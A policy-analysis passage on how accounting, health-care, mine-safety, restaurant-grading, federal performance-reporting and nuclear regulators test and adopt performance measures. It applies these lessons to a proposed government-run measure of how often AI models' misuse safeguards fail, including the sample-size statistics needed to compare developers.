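The Governmental Accounting Standards Board, which sets accounting rules for American state and local governments, issued voluntary guidelines in 2010 on reporting how well public services perform. According to the Journal of Accountancy (2010), the board wants this information to be relevant, understandable, comparable, timely, consistent and reliable.

American health care uses a different list of criteria. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, contracts with the research organisation Battelle to endorse measures of health-care quality. Committees that include patients, clinicians and researchers vote on each measure, and endorsement requires 75% agreement. *Get a Clue About Measure Reviews* (Gross, Rawlings and Michie, 2024) lists the criteria as importance, feasibility, scientific acceptability, and use and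 usability, with equity as an optional fifth.

Both lists can be applied to one AI measure, the failure rate of safeguards against misuse. Suppose that twice a year a government team makes 500 attempts to get each developer's best public model to give prohibited help, and publishes the percentage that succeed. The accountants' criteria are listed below with plain-language meanings.

| Accounting criterion | What it requires | How the safeguard failure rate does |
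|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The figure bears on a decision that readers face | Well. A regulator could demand repairs to a weak model |
| Understandability | Ordinary readers can grasp it | Fairly well, though some may think that 2% of all users get dangerous help |
| Comparability | Differences between developers reflect safety, not method | Well if one team attacks every model, badly if each developer tests its own |
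| Timeliness | It arrives while it can still affect the decision | Badly, if a model comes out just after a round of tests |
| Consistency | The method stays the same from one period to the next | Badly. Attackers have to keep changing their methods |
| Reliability | Readers can trust it to be accurate and free from bias | Moderately. It depends on the graders and the number of attempts |

Accountants use "reliability" broadly. It covers much of what the previous section treated as validity, as well as getting the same result twice.

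The health-care criteria below follow Gross and colleagues' wording closely.

| Health-care criterion | What it requires | How the safeguard failure rate does |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | The measure is evidence-based and meaningful, and matters for improvement where performance varies or falls short | Well, as long as some models still fail |
| Feasibility | The data are readily available, or people can capture them without undue burden | Moderately. The team needs skilled attackers and expert graders |
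| Scientific acceptability | The measure produces consistent and credible results | Moderately, for the same reasons as under reliability |
| Use and usability | Its audiences can use the results for both accountability and improvement | Well, if the team privately shows each developer the attacks that worked |

The equity criterion concerns whether a measure can reveal differences in care between groups of patients. A rough equivalent for AI developers would be to report the failure rate by language, since a model might refuse a request in English but answer it in Swahili.

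On both lists, the measure looks worth having if a single team runs it. Its main weaknesses are its cost and the difficulty of following it over several years.

### Where the lists agree and disagree

The lists all require figures that matter and that readers can believe. The National Quality Forum, which endorsed health-care measures before Battelle did, stopped reviewing any measure that fell short on importance or scientific acceptability, according to its *Measuring Performance*. An AI regulator should do the same, because a meaningless figure isn't useful even if it costs little to collect.

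The accountants' six characteristics don't include cost, and the health-care criteria have no separate item for timeliness. An AI regulator needs both.

Accounting and health care conflict most sharply over consistency. Accountants want the method to stay the same so that readers can see a trend. But CMS explains that a health-care measure loses its endorsement once no meaningful gap in care remains or its results have plateaued. PQA, which endorses its own measures, likewise considers retiring those that have "topped out".

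Developers train their models against known attacks, so by 2028 a set of attacks from 2026 might not succeed against any model. If a regulator kept using that set, its results would be comparable from round to round, but they would all be zero. If it wrote new attacks for every round, it couldn't tell whether a change in the results came from the models or from the attacks.

The usual way to compare results across two versions of a test is to run both versions once on the same models. Suppose a model fails 1% of the old attacks and 8% of the new ones, and its successor fails 6% of the new ones. The successor has improved, but anyone who saw only the published 1% and 6% would conclude that it had become worse.

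Endorsed health-care measures get a full review every five years, with a status report after three. That is much too slow for AI, where the hacking scores of OpenAI's models nearly tripled in about three months. A regulator should check after every round whether a test still shows differences between the models.

Dropping an outgrown test completely can be a mistake, however, because a newly trained model may lose a protection that its predecessor had. According to Battelle's *Endorsement & Maintenance*, the National Quality Forum had a "reserve status" for measures that it kept only for periodic monitoring, a category that Battelle no longer uses. Reserve status would suit AI safety tests well. The team could rerun a small sample of old attacks once a year and publish the result only if something had changed.

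### The burden of reporting

How much work a measure takes to report depends largely on whether the data already exist. Of the five items suggested earlier for a first requirement, response times add little work once a company is recording its incidents, but having a second reviewer check a sample of code changes is new work every quarter. It also takes time from experienced engineers, who might otherwise be fixing safety problems.

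The government pays too. New York City set aside $3.2 million to introduce restaurant grades, which raised its food safety budget by roughly 19%.

Measures that are each worth the effort of reporting can still be too burdensome together. CMS therefore has a separate process, which Gross and colleagues call Measure Set Review, for deciding which measures should stay in a programme. Its committees look for redundant measures and weigh the burden of reporting each one. A similar redundancy in AI would be three states asking for the same incident count, each with a slightly different definition.

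### How many tests it takes to tell two developers apart

Suppose the government team finds that developer A's model fails 2% of its 500 tests and developer B's model fails 3%. That is 10 failures against 15. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the team calculates the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

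Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and n is the number of tests on each model. With 500 tests each,

√[(0.02 × 0.98)/500 + (0.03 × 0.97)/500] ≈ 0.0099

or 0.99 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference.

| | 500 tests each | 5,000 tests each |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 and 15 | 100 and 150 |
| Observed difference | 1 point | 1 point |
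| Standard error | 0.99 points | 0.31 points |
| 95% interval for the difference | −0.9 to 2.9 points | 0.4 to 1.6 points |
| Chance of detecting a real difference of this size | About 17% | About 89% |

With 500 tests, the interval includes zero, so the two models could be equally safe, or B's could be slightly safer. With 5,000, the interval lies entirely above zero. The last row assumes that the true rates are 2% and 3%. Even then, 500 tests would miss the difference about five times in six, and the safer model would look worse about one time in eight. The team would need about 3,800 tests on each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

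This precision takes a lot of expert time. If an expert takes six minutes to grade an answer, 500 answers take 50 hours and 5,000 take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for each model. Harder attacks by experts may reduce the number of tests needed. If they raised the failure rates to 20% and 30%, 500 tests would be enough, because the difference would be 10 points with a margin of error of about 5. However, the model that best resists expert attacks may not be the one that best resists ordinary ones.

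The calculation also assumes 5,000 separate attacks. If a team instead runs 500 attacks ten times each, the ten results for each attack will tend to be alike. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the 5,000 attempts provide about as much information as 900 independent ones, which is too few to distinguish 2% from 3% reliably. Using the same attacks on both models recovers some of the lost precision.

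Comparing many developers also increases the chance of finding a false difference. Six developers make 15 pairs. If all six were equally safe, testing every pair at the 5% significance level would still produce a false difference in 0.75 pairs per round on average. A regulator would do better to publish each rate with its uncertainty interval than to rank the developers.

### Mine safety records in financial reports

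Requiring companies to report a figure may also make them safer. Battelle's reviewers consider this kind of effect when they assess whether using a measure will make good health outcomes more likely without increasing the risk of unintended harms. Some of the clearest evidence on safety disclosure comes from American mines.

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks, that covers mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) requires these companies to include specified safety violations, penalties, legal actions and deaths in their regular financial reports. If inspectors find an imminent danger, the company must also file a notice within four business days.

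Mine inspectors had been publishing nearly all of this information on a government website since 2000, so the law mainly changed who was likely to see it.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compares mines whose owners had to report with mines whose owners didn't, from 2002 to 2013. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other, so anything that affected all mines equally, such as better equipment, cancels out. The analysis of citations (inspectors' formal findings of violations) covers 2,726 mines in the reporting group and 23,533 in the other.

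Relative to the other mines, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries per hour worked by about 13%. The injury figure matters more, since inspectors might have become reluctant to write citations that would end up in a financial report. Christensen and colleagues counted only injuries that led to death, permanent disability or at least a week off work, because companies can't easily hide those. Minor citations, which owners didn't have to report, also fell. They should have risen if inspectors had simply been downgrading serious violations.

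Safety reduced productivity at coal mines in the reporting group. They produced about 7% less per hour worked, which Christensen and colleagues estimate raised labour costs by 0.9% of revenue.

The main doubt is that listed companies may have reacted more strongly than private ones to the public anger after the disaster, even without the new rule. Christensen and colleagues checked this against a 2006 mine safety law, which also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. Listed and private companies responded alike that time. This is good evidence against the doubt, although it comes from only one earlier episode.

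Putting the information in financial reports could make a difference even though it was already public. Few people visited the website, and it often listed a mine under a subsidiary whose parent company was hard to trace. Financial reports combine the records of all a company's mines and reach investors and journalists, and top managers must sign them. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% in the two days after a company filed an imminent danger notice, and by 2% after its first. Before the law, similar orders on the website had no detectable effect on prices. The price evidence is weaker than the injury evidence, and several results only just reach the loosest conventional level of significance.

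### Restaurant grades and the effect that disappeared

Los Angeles restaurant grades were long the standard example of successful disclosure. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. Simon, Leslie and colleagues (2005) put the fall at 13.1%. Nearly 30 places around the world adopted grades after the 2003 study, and researchers later found that its result came up in 61% of the public debates they identified about adoption.

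*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the result did not hold up when more years of data were included. The three researchers had trusted the result enough to plan their own experiment around it. A large salmonella outbreak, linked mainly to contaminated eggs, had hit Southern California before the grades began, and cases were already falling by 1998. That year the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

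Ho and colleagues then applied the original statistical model to the other Southern California counties, as if they too had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its policy, but the model still estimated an effect of about 24%, close to the 27% it estimated for Los Angeles from the same data. When they compared Los Angeles with those counties and let food poisoning follow a different trend from other digestive illness, the estimated effect of compulsory grades was zero.

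The grades may still have had a modest benefit despite the zero estimate, because the standard error implies a 95% interval from a fall in illness of about 18% to a rise of about 22%. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine Jin and Leslie's other findings, that inspection scores rose and customers responded to the grades. Restaurants may well have become cleaner without a detectable change in illness.

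Other disclosure schemes have had mixed results too. Ho and colleagues cite research that found nursing home ratings had a minimal effect on patients' choices, and a study that found heart surgery report cards did more harm than good because of how hospitals selected patients.

### What this means for AI developers

In both the mines and the restaurants, government inspectors collected the data and the public could see the results. But the published figure was more closely tied to the harm in the mines. A mine's owner controls most of what injures its miners, whereas people also get food poisoning from eggs they cook at home. The effect on mines was also easier to measure, because researchers could compare thousands of mines under the new rule with thousands outside it. The restaurant grades were introduced in one county just as an epidemic was ending. The difference in results may therefore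 reflect what researchers could detect as much as what disclosure achieved.

Some measures of an AI developer's safety track harm more closely than others. A company controls whether its agents break into other people's systems, so a count of break-ins is like a count of mine injuries. Fraud committed with a model is more like food poisoning, because it also depends on criminals, banks and victims.

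AI development mostly lacks the inspectors that mining has. Federal inspectors must visit each surface mine at least twice a year and each underground mine at least four times, whether or not the owner agrees. An AI developer finds and counts its own incidents, so it could improve its figures by searching less thoroughly. The mine results are therefore better evidence for publishing government measurements than for publishing companies' reports about themselves.

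The mine study is also evidence about the effect of making safety figures public. California's quarterly summaries of internal risk go only to a state office, so investors and customers can't react to them. Confidential reports can still help if the office acts on them, but the mine study doesn't show that they will. Where figures are public, shareholders may put less pressure on a company like Google, where AI models are only part of the business, than on one that mainly develops them. Christensen and colleagues found that share prices generally reacted more strongly when a mine's owner was mainly a mining company.

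It will be hard to determine whether an AI rule has worked. There are only a few frontier developers, and a new law usually covers all of them at once, which leaves no comparison group. Improvement in the reported figures won't be enough to show that the rule worked. In 1998 a Los Angeles County official announced that restaurant grades had made food safer, but the only evidence he could offer was that the grades had gone up, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inspection Grades Up for Eateries in County*. A regulator that wants better evidence should start measuring something that companies don't report themselves, such as the safeguard failure rate found by the government team, at least a year before the requirement begins.

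## How trials shaped government performance reporting in the United States

In the 1990s, Congress had federal agencies go through a trial phase of performance reporting, a limited period in which an authority collects measures to learn whether they work before requiring them. Nearly every federal agency then had to report. From the 1980s, an accounting board also encouraged state and local governments to experiment with similar reports, but those never became compulsory.

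### A trial with a date for the mandate

Congress passed the Government Performance and Results Act in August 1993. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' report on the bill, *Government Performance and Results Act of 1993* (1993), cites a poll in which Americans believed, on average, that the federal government wasted as much as 48 cents of every tax dollar. The committee thought that neither Congress nor federal programme managers knew enough about results to do much about the waste.

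U.S. Congress' *Government Performance and Results Act of 1993* (1993) requires each agency to write a strategic plan covering at least five years, a yearly performance plan with measurable goals, and a yearly report comparing results with those goals. It distinguishes outcome measures from output measures, which count activity or effort. In the committee's example, the number of people who complete a job training course is an output, and an increase in their rate of long-term employment is an outcome.

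Senators had been working on the bill since 1990, and in August 1992 the committee added a three-year trial. Two earlier efforts to reform federal management through budgeting had disappointed, and the committee did not want to attempt "too much, too soon". It had also heard from Sunnyvale, California, which began measuring performance in its public safety department in 1973 and gradually extended the system to every service. By the 1990s Sunnyvale tracked hundreds of measures, such as whether police answered 90% of emergency calls within 5.6 minutes.

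The act provided for three sets of pilot projects.

| What the pilots were to try out | Pilots required | Would it apply to all agencies without another law? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly performance plans and reports | At least 10 agencies, fiscal years 1994 to 1996 | Yes, with plans for fiscal year 1999 and the first reports by 31 March 2000 | 28 agencies took part, and the requirement followed |
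| Waivers of administrative rules, in return for better results | At least 5 agencies, fiscal years 1995 and 1996 | Yes, agencies could request waivers from fiscal year 1999 | No pilot took place |
| Budgets showing what performance each level of funding would buy | At least 5 agencies, fiscal years 1998 and 1999 | No | The pilots started late, and no statutory requirement followed |

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the President's budget, had to report on the "benefits, costs, and usefulness" of the first set of trials by 1 May 1997. Strategic plans from all agencies were due that September. An unfavourable report would not have stopped the requirement, because Congress would have had to pass another law to cancel or delay it. The committee wanted this because it expected resistance from agencies and feared that a new administration could stall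 a reform that rested only on a presidential directive. Fixed dates also gave agencies outside the trial notice to start preparing.

### What the pilots found

OMB made it easy to join the pilots. It had accepted 21 departments and agencies by the end of January 1994, and 28 after two more rounds, including all 14 cabinet departments. They ran over 70 projects covering about a quarter of the federal civilian workforce, according to OMB's *The Government Performance and Results Act* (1997). Some pilots covered only a small office, but the Internal Revenue Service, the Social Security Administration and the Forest Service took part as whole organisations. The projects covered 28 of 30 kinds of government activity, all except health care and electric power, where many measures were already in use.

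The timetable was tight because the drafters had set the dates in the summer of 1992 and nobody changed them when the bill took another year to pass. The first pilot plans therefore covered only half a year, from April to September 1994. Reports on that period were due on 31 March 1995. According to the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits for Congress, only 34 of the 52 pilots in the first round had submitted one by mid-June.

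Many of the goals could not be measured. An agency that could not express a goal as a number could instead describe what a minimally effective programme and a successful one would look like, but pilots often provided neither a number nor a description. Some agencies also set goals for their processes instead of their results. Managers usually control their own processes, and staff repeatedly objected to being held accountable for results that depended more on other people. This was a particular problem for programmes that the federal government funds and states or cities run.

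Several agencies substantially cut their lists of goals and indicators. OMB counted this as progress because the agencies had worked out which measures mattered and could write shorter, clearer plans. Officials at the Department of Agriculture, however, told GAO that they had dropped some measures from a pilot project's plan because they had no way to collect the data. Readers could not have told from the shorter list alone why an agency had dropped measures.

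OMB withdrew about a tenth of the designations over the three years. Some offices had been reorganised or had their programmes restructured, and others could not produce the data needed to set goals and report on them. Goals also often changed from year to year, which is to be expected in a trial but makes trends hard to see.

OMB's finding that the plans and reports cost little is weak. It had not added up the costs, although the act required it to assess them. No pilot received extra money, but OMB acknowledged that agencies might have been reluctant to ask for it, because a request could look like an admission that their managers had been working without useful measures.

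OMB, which was evaluating pilots it had run itself, concluded that virtually everything the government does can be measured in some way, and that the mandate would have had little prospect of success without the pilots. The range of activities supports the first claim, although "in some way" allows for very poor measures. The second claim is plausible but impossible to check, because no comparable mandate went ahead without a trial.

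The pilots influenced how OMB applied the act but did not lead to any change in the act itself, since OMB recommended none. OMB wrote the instructions for plans with the agencies and revised them each year as problems appeared. It also concluded from early experience that agencies outside the trial should start well before 1997, and it began asking for performance information in its budget reviews.

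### The auditors' view in 1997

GAO's separate review, *Managing for Results* (1997), was less encouraging. GAO staff held 68 structured interviews with officials from 40 programmes, about half of which were official pilots. The officials rated 30 possible difficulties, and 93% described at least one as a great or very great challenge. Eight of the ten hardest tasks came early, when programmes were setting goals and choosing measures. The hardest was moving from counting activities to measuring results.

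Only 27% of the officials said that their programme had completed every stage once, from setting goals to reporting results. The figure was 38% among the pilots and 19% among the other programmes. The difference may mean that the trial helped, but the pilots had volunteered and may already have been better prepared. GAO warned that typical programmes would probably find measurement harder than either group did.

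Programmes that administer regulations were furthest behind, at 11%. The group was small, perhaps only nine officials, so the exact figure means little. The officials said their programmes often relied on regulated businesses to report their own compliance, and that they had trouble checking the data and getting it in the form they wanted. They also found it hard to separate the effect of their own work from other influences on the outcome.

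Officials responsible for preventing rare events, such as floods or attempts to assassinate the President, had a similar problem because they could not show that their programme was the reason nothing happened in a given year. Some programmes with distant goals measured a step that research had linked to the result, which works only as long as that step still leads to the result. For example, one that aimed to reduce deaths from breast cancer set yearly goals for the number of women screened.

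A study of federal economic development grants shows that a simple outcome measure can mislead. Incomes grew significantly faster in counties that received the grants than in counties that did not. But once the researchers allowed for other influences, the grants had a very small effect while the money was arriving and no significant effect in the three years afterwards. A yearly report comparing only growth rates would have credited the programme with growth it had not caused.

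GAO's main assessment, *The Government Performance and Results Act* (1997), came out in June 1997, four months before the mandate began. It predicted that agencies would meet their deadlines but that the quality of their plans would be highly uneven. GAO had surveyed about 1,300 federal managers, of whom 72% gave usable answers. Fewer than a third said their programmes had measures of results to a great or very great extent. About 57% saw a strong commitment to results among their agency's leaders, but only about 16% said managers above them based programme changes on information about results to a similar extent.

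GAO found few examples of substantial improvement overall, but there were some. The Social Security Administration used its figures to improve its national telephone service, partly by assigning more staff to answer calls. In a year, the share of callers who got a busy signal fell from 49% to 34%. GAO also cited the health service for military veterans, which reported that deaths from heart procedures had fallen by an average of 13% over eight years. This is weaker evidence for the act, because the service was not a pilot and the eight years began well before 1993.

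### The pilots that never started

The act was meant to give managers more freedom over staff, purchasing and budgets in return for being accountable for results. The second set of pilots was supposed to test this by exempting agencies from administrative rules and measuring how their performance changed.

Eight agencies submitted 61 waiver requests on behalf of 14 organisations. OMB and the other offices in charge of the rules found 35 impermissible, 25 of them because a statute imposed the rule and the act gave no power to waive statutes. They approved nine under other powers, reached compromises on seven, and did not need to decide five because the rule no longer existed. Four requests never received a decision, and an agency withdrew the remaining one. OMB then chose no pilots.

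GAO's *Managerial Accountability and Flexibility Pilot Did Not Work As Intended* (1997) gives three causes of the pilot's problems. First, other reforms had removed much of the need for waivers. The government had abolished its personnel manual of about 10,000 pages, and a new law capped the number of federal employees, so OMB felt unable to waive the staffing limits that many agencies wanted to escape. Second, agencies could get waivers more easily through a separate programme that didn't require them to show any effect on performance. Third, OMB did not keep agencies well informed. Officials in five of the eight agencies said that they never heard how their requests were progressing, what was wrong with them or how to improve them. Two agencies kept following rules that they no longer had to follow, because nobody had formally told them that their requests had been approved.

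OMB attributed the lack of a trial more to the requests themselves. The tax service had four waivers approved, but they were so minor that OMB could not connect them to any goal in the agency's plan. Measuring their effect would have meant adding trivial goals. OMB decided it was better to run no trial than one nobody could take seriously. That was reasonable given those requests, but it doesn't explain why OMB gave so little help in preparing better ones, when it had coached applicants for the first set of pilots.

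Agencies therefore got the reporting without the promised freedom. In 1997, GAO surveyed senior executives in some of the pilots. About 40% said that managers at their level had, to a great or very great extent, the authority they needed to help meet their agency's goals, while 56% recalled having that much authority three years earlier. The earlier figure relies on memory, which is unreliable, and the act may not have caused the decline. Still, agencies that had volunteered in the hope of more freedom had reason to be disappointed.

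### After the mandate

Agencies sent Congress their first strategic plans in 1997, their first yearly plans with the budget for fiscal year 1999, and their first reports in 2000. The early years were "lumpy", as OMB had predicted. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Performance and Results Act* (2004) says that the House majority leadership found the first yearly plans disappointing and complained that agencies lacked reliable data. In 2000 the chairman of the Senate committee said that most of the first reports did not show Congress or the public what agencies were doing and how well.

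Reporting improved faster than managers' use of it. GAO's *Managing for Results* (2001) found that agencies differed widely in how much their managers focused on results. By the act's tenth anniversary, managers reported having significantly more of the measures it called for, and the plans and reports that GAO reviewed were better than the first ones. But GAO's *Results-Oriented Government* (2004) also found that managers in some areas still had trouble setting outcome goals and collecting useful data, as the pilots had a decade earlier. GAO's *Managing for Results* (2005) described performance measurement as slowly but increasingly becoming part of how agencies worked. Congress kept the system and updated it in the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010 (Budget Counsel, *Government Performance and Results Act of 1993*).

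The budgeting pilots, by contrast, did not lead to a legal requirement. They were supposed to show Congress what it would get for more or less money. In the Senate committee's hypothetical example, visitors rate the national parks at 3.7 out of 5, and the Park Service estimates that 5% more funding would raise the score to 4.0 and 5% less would lower it to 3.5. An agency needs good cost accounts to make such an estimate, and few had them. OMB delayed the pilots by a year. Under the act, requiring performance budgets would take a new law, and in January 2001 OMB declined to recommend one. According to the Congressional Research Service, OMB nevertheless later instructed agencies to submit performance budgets if they could.

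### Service efforts and accomplishments reporting

State and local governments had a trial with no end date. The Governmental Accounting Standards Board, which sets their accounting rules, wanted them to report on "service efforts and accomplishments", meaning what a public service costs, how much it does and what it achieves. For example, a city's report on its roads might give the money spent on repairs, the miles resurfaced and the share of streets in good condition.

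In 1987 the board passed its first resolution encouraging governments to experiment, according to *Service Efforts and Accomplishments Reporting*, a policy statement that the Government Finance Officers Association (GFOA) adopted in June 1993. Some accounts give 1985, but 1987 is better supported because GFOA was following the board's work closely and wrote only six years afterwards. The board passed a second resolution in 1989.

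In 1994 the board adopted a non-binding concepts statement, in which it recognised performance information as part of the financial reporting that governments owe to outsiders. The Sloan Foundation then gave the board several million dollars for research and experiments. *Voluntary Online Performance Reporting in the 50 US States* (Cheng, Smith and Smith, 2008) recounts that the board's staff produced several reports over the following years but never proposed a compulsory standard.

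One of those reports, published in 2003, suggested 16 criteria that governments could use to communicate performance well in their own reports, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Government Accounting* (2004). An association of government accountants soon began awarding certificates to local governments for good reports, based on 17 criteria. These include clear goals, a focus on key measures, information about reliability, and a comparison with earlier periods, targets or other bodies. A report could meet all 17 without including any figure that another city also reported.

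In January 2006, Cheng and colleagues searched the websites of the prison and transport departments in all 50 states and found reports from 48 prison departments and 42 transport departments. They searched generously, taking the best single document on each site and including "annual report" and "statistics" among their search terms. The count shows that states were willing to publish information, but not that they published comparable measures of results.

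The board's last major publication on the subject was a set of guidelines in 2010, which kept reporting voluntary more than twenty years after the first resolution. The guidelines contain the six characteristics discussed earlier and list four essential parts of a report: its purpose and scope, the government's main goals, its key measures, and a discussion of results and challenges.

### The finance officers' objections

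The GFOA represents many of the officials who would have had to prepare the reports. It supported performance measurement, and in 1993 it joined the board in encouraging governments to experiment. But it objected to the prospect of an accounting board making the results compulsory.

The 1993 statement was mainly about expertise. The association accepted that an accounting board could set rules for reporting what a service costs. But it argued that people who know a service should decide how to measure its quality, such as how well a school teaches or a fire department responds. It also worried that the project would distract the board from an overdue overhaul of ordinary financial reports.

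By June 2002 the association had hardened its position. GFOA's *Performance Measurement and the Governmental Accounting Standards Board* argued that a measure is useful only if it relates to a government's own goals. These goals differ from place to place, and in a democracy elected and appointed officials choose them. A national board that prescribed measures would in effect be choosing the goals. Even voluntary measures would put pressure on governments to conform, because what a government measures tends to influence what it does. The association added that including the figures in financial reports would bring in outside auditors and raise costs, when internal checks would be enough.

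Over the years, the board replied that performance measures had always been part of its charter and that reporting them was an important way for governments to account for what they did. It promised to consult specialists in the services concerned, but the GFOA answered that the board would still make the final decision. In November 2006 the foundation that oversees the board confirmed that performance measures were within the board's charter and that the board could set standards for them if its usual consultations led it to do so. The board put the subject on its formal agenda in April 2007 and issued the voluntary guidelines three years later.

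The dispute over jurisdiction thus ended in the board's favour, but the board still did not issue a mandate. The argument about goals was harder to answer, and the board largely avoided it in the 2010 guidelines by advising governments on how to present their goals and measures while leaving them free to choose both.

The association was right that no measure is neutral. A police department that must report its response times will probably pay more attention to them, perhaps at the expense of preventing crime. But this is a reason to choose common measures carefully, and the same problem arises with measures that a government picks for itself. The association's 1993 statement even favoured standardising measures outside financial reporting, provided that other professional bodies took part. The argument about outside auditors is weaker, because an internal auditor works for the government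 being audited.

Common measures were also possible in practice. The federal Office of Child Support Enforcement, one of the 1990s pilots, found that states and counties disagreed about what counted as a case, so nobody could compare their performance. The office worked with them on a standard definition, which the states agreed to use in their reports. But that agreement covered a single programme with a fairly clear purpose, and an accounting board trying to write measures for every service in thousands of towns would have had a much harder job.

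### Long-term fiscal projections

In 2009, the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board issued Statement 36, which required the government's yearly financial report to project federal income and spending far into the future so that readers could judge whether current policies were affordable.

The projections first appeared for fiscal year 2010 as supplementary information, which auditors examine only to a limited extent. The board planned to make them a basic financial statement, subject to full audit, from fiscal year 2013. It postponed the change by a year in 2013 and by another year in 2014, so it took effect for fiscal year 2015. Even after five years of supplementary reporting, GAO could not give an opinion on the statement when it audited it, mainly because of doubts about projected Medicare savings and weaknesses in the government's financial controls.

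### Why some trials led to a mandate

Because the 1993 act set a date for federal performance plans, anyone who wanted to stop them had to get a bill through Congress. Supporters of service efforts reporting, by contrast, had to win a decision from the accounting board before anything became compulsory, and opponents only had to keep objecting. The date also seems to have mattered within the 1993 act, whose three sets of pilots involved the same Congress, agencies and budget office. Performance plans had a date and became compulsory, while performance budgets needed another law and never got one, though they were also much harder to produce. The fiscal projections show that a date can slip without the requirement being lost, as long as each delay comes with a new date.

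Authority over the reporting bodies mattered too. Congress creates federal agencies and decides their funding, and OMB reviews their budget requests every year, so an agency that ignored the act would have had to explain itself to both. The state and local accounting board had less power, because states have substantial freedom to set their own accounting policies and the board depended on the cooperation of the finance officers who opposed it. But the board's experience after 2006 suggests that formal authority is not enough, since by then it had permission to set a standard and chose to issue guidelines instead.

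The two schemes also differed in whose goals they measured. Federal agencies wrote their own goals, based on the missions Congress had given them in law, and had to consult Congress about their strategic plans. A city council had no comparable say over measures written by a national accounting board. GAO found that earlier federal reforms had often failed because nothing reconciled what Congress wanted to know with what agencies wanted to plan. The consultations gave each side a regular occasion to raise those disagreements, though they did not end them.

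There are too few examples to tell how much each condition contributed, especially since the federal plans had all three. Letting agencies choose their own goals probably did the most to make the act acceptable, but it meant that every agency had to report on its performance without any requirement to use common measures. Those had to be worked out separately, as when the child support office and the states agreed on what counted as a case.

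## How reactor and hospital regulators tried out measures before requiring them

Federal agencies under the 1993 act chose most of their own measures, but American nuclear plants and hospitals send standardized figures to a regulator, which is closer to what AI developers would face. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tested its indicators for six months before extending them to every reactor. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, planned its first voluntary collection for a new kind of hospital measure in 2018 and was still revising the requirements eight years later.

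### What the reactor indicators replaced

Until late 1998, the NRC issued a report on each plant every 12 to 24 months, with ratings from 1 to 3. Its senior managers also kept a watch list of plants that worried them. The industry hated the watch list, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the ratings had critics too. *Reactor Oversight Process*, a history by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC, traces the end of the ratings to March 1996, when *Time* magazine put safety problems at the Millstone plant on its cover.

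The replacement, called the Reactor Oversight Process, was meant to leave less room for subjective judgement. It combined 19 indicators that plant owners report with the NRC's own inspections. Each indicator and inspection finding gets a colour, and the colours determine how much extra attention a plant receives. Inspectors also check the indicators and cover matters that no indicator measures.

Before trying out the indicators, NRC staff compared them with the agency's earlier judgements of 17 reactors. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) reports that the indicators generally distinguished poor plants from superior ones but were worse at separating average plants from the rest. Some of the poorly rated plants had design problems that no indicator captured. The comparison is modest evidence that the indicators were valid, because the earlier judgements came from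 the subjective system that the NRC wanted to replace.

### A six-month pilot with pass marks

The pilot ran from 30 May to 27 November 1999 at 13 reactors on nine sites. The plants differed in design and performance, according to the NRC's *Pilot Program*. During the pilot, the NRC inspected these plants and took enforcement action under the new rules.

Unlike the 1993 federal trials, the pilot had success criteria, which the NRC (1999) had set out in its plan. The NRC also appointed a panel to judge the results. It called the panel independent, but six of the 13 members were NRC managers and five came from the industry. The other two were an Illinois state official and David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists. *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (Travers, 2000), the NRC staff's account of the trial, includes the panel's full report. The table gives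 six of the pilot's success criteria.

| Question | Pass mark | Panel's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Can plants report the indicators accurately? | By the end, each indicator accurate at 8 of 9 sites | Not met |
| Can they report on time? | All data within one business day of the due date | Met |
| Can the NRC rate inspection findings promptly? | All of the most detailed evaluations within 120 days | Not met |
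| Does the NRC respond as its rules prescribe? | At most one departure | Met, but no plant had serious problems |
| Can the public see the results? | Online within 30 days for 8 of 9 sites | Not met |
| Does inspection take less staff time? | Fewer hours than under the old system | Too little data |

The NRC said there were 19 criteria, though the panel's report lists 20. The panel found that the pilot met ten and missed four, and that there was too little evidence to decide another four. It did not examine the last two.

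The panel still recommended using the system everywhere. Under the NRC's plan, a missed criterion was a problem to fix and did not automatically stop the programme. Most reporting errors were minor, and only a few would have changed the NRC's response to a plant. But some plants made substantial errors for some time. Travers attributes most of the errors to ambiguous definitions and the difficulty of collecting historical data.

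As a result, the NRC rewrote the guidance on failures of safety systems, which many plants had misread, and gave owners 21 days instead of 14 to submit each report. It also dropped an indicator of leakage from the containment building. Some plants recorded the leakage as they found it and others only what remained after repairs, so the indicator measured different things at different plants.

The NRC needed more data to set thresholds than the pilot plants could supply. In January 2000 all plants submitted historical figures, and the NRC used them to revise several thresholds. For example, it lowered the limit for unplanned changes in power from eight per 7,000 hours to six.

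The commissioners approved full use on 28 March 2000, and it began on 2 April at every operating plant except D.C. Cook. In follow-up instructions that May, *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2000) recorded the commissioners' view that full use would "inevitably reveal issues" that the pilot had not. The staff had to report on the first year by June 2001.

The pilot's largest gap was that none of its plants got into serious trouble. The NRC sorts plants into five columns by performance, and the pilot tested only the first two in practice. Staff tested the other three on paper, using events at other plants. Some regional inspectors also doubted that the system would reveal a plant's decline before the plant had lost much of its safety margin, and the six-month pilot was too short to find out whether it would.

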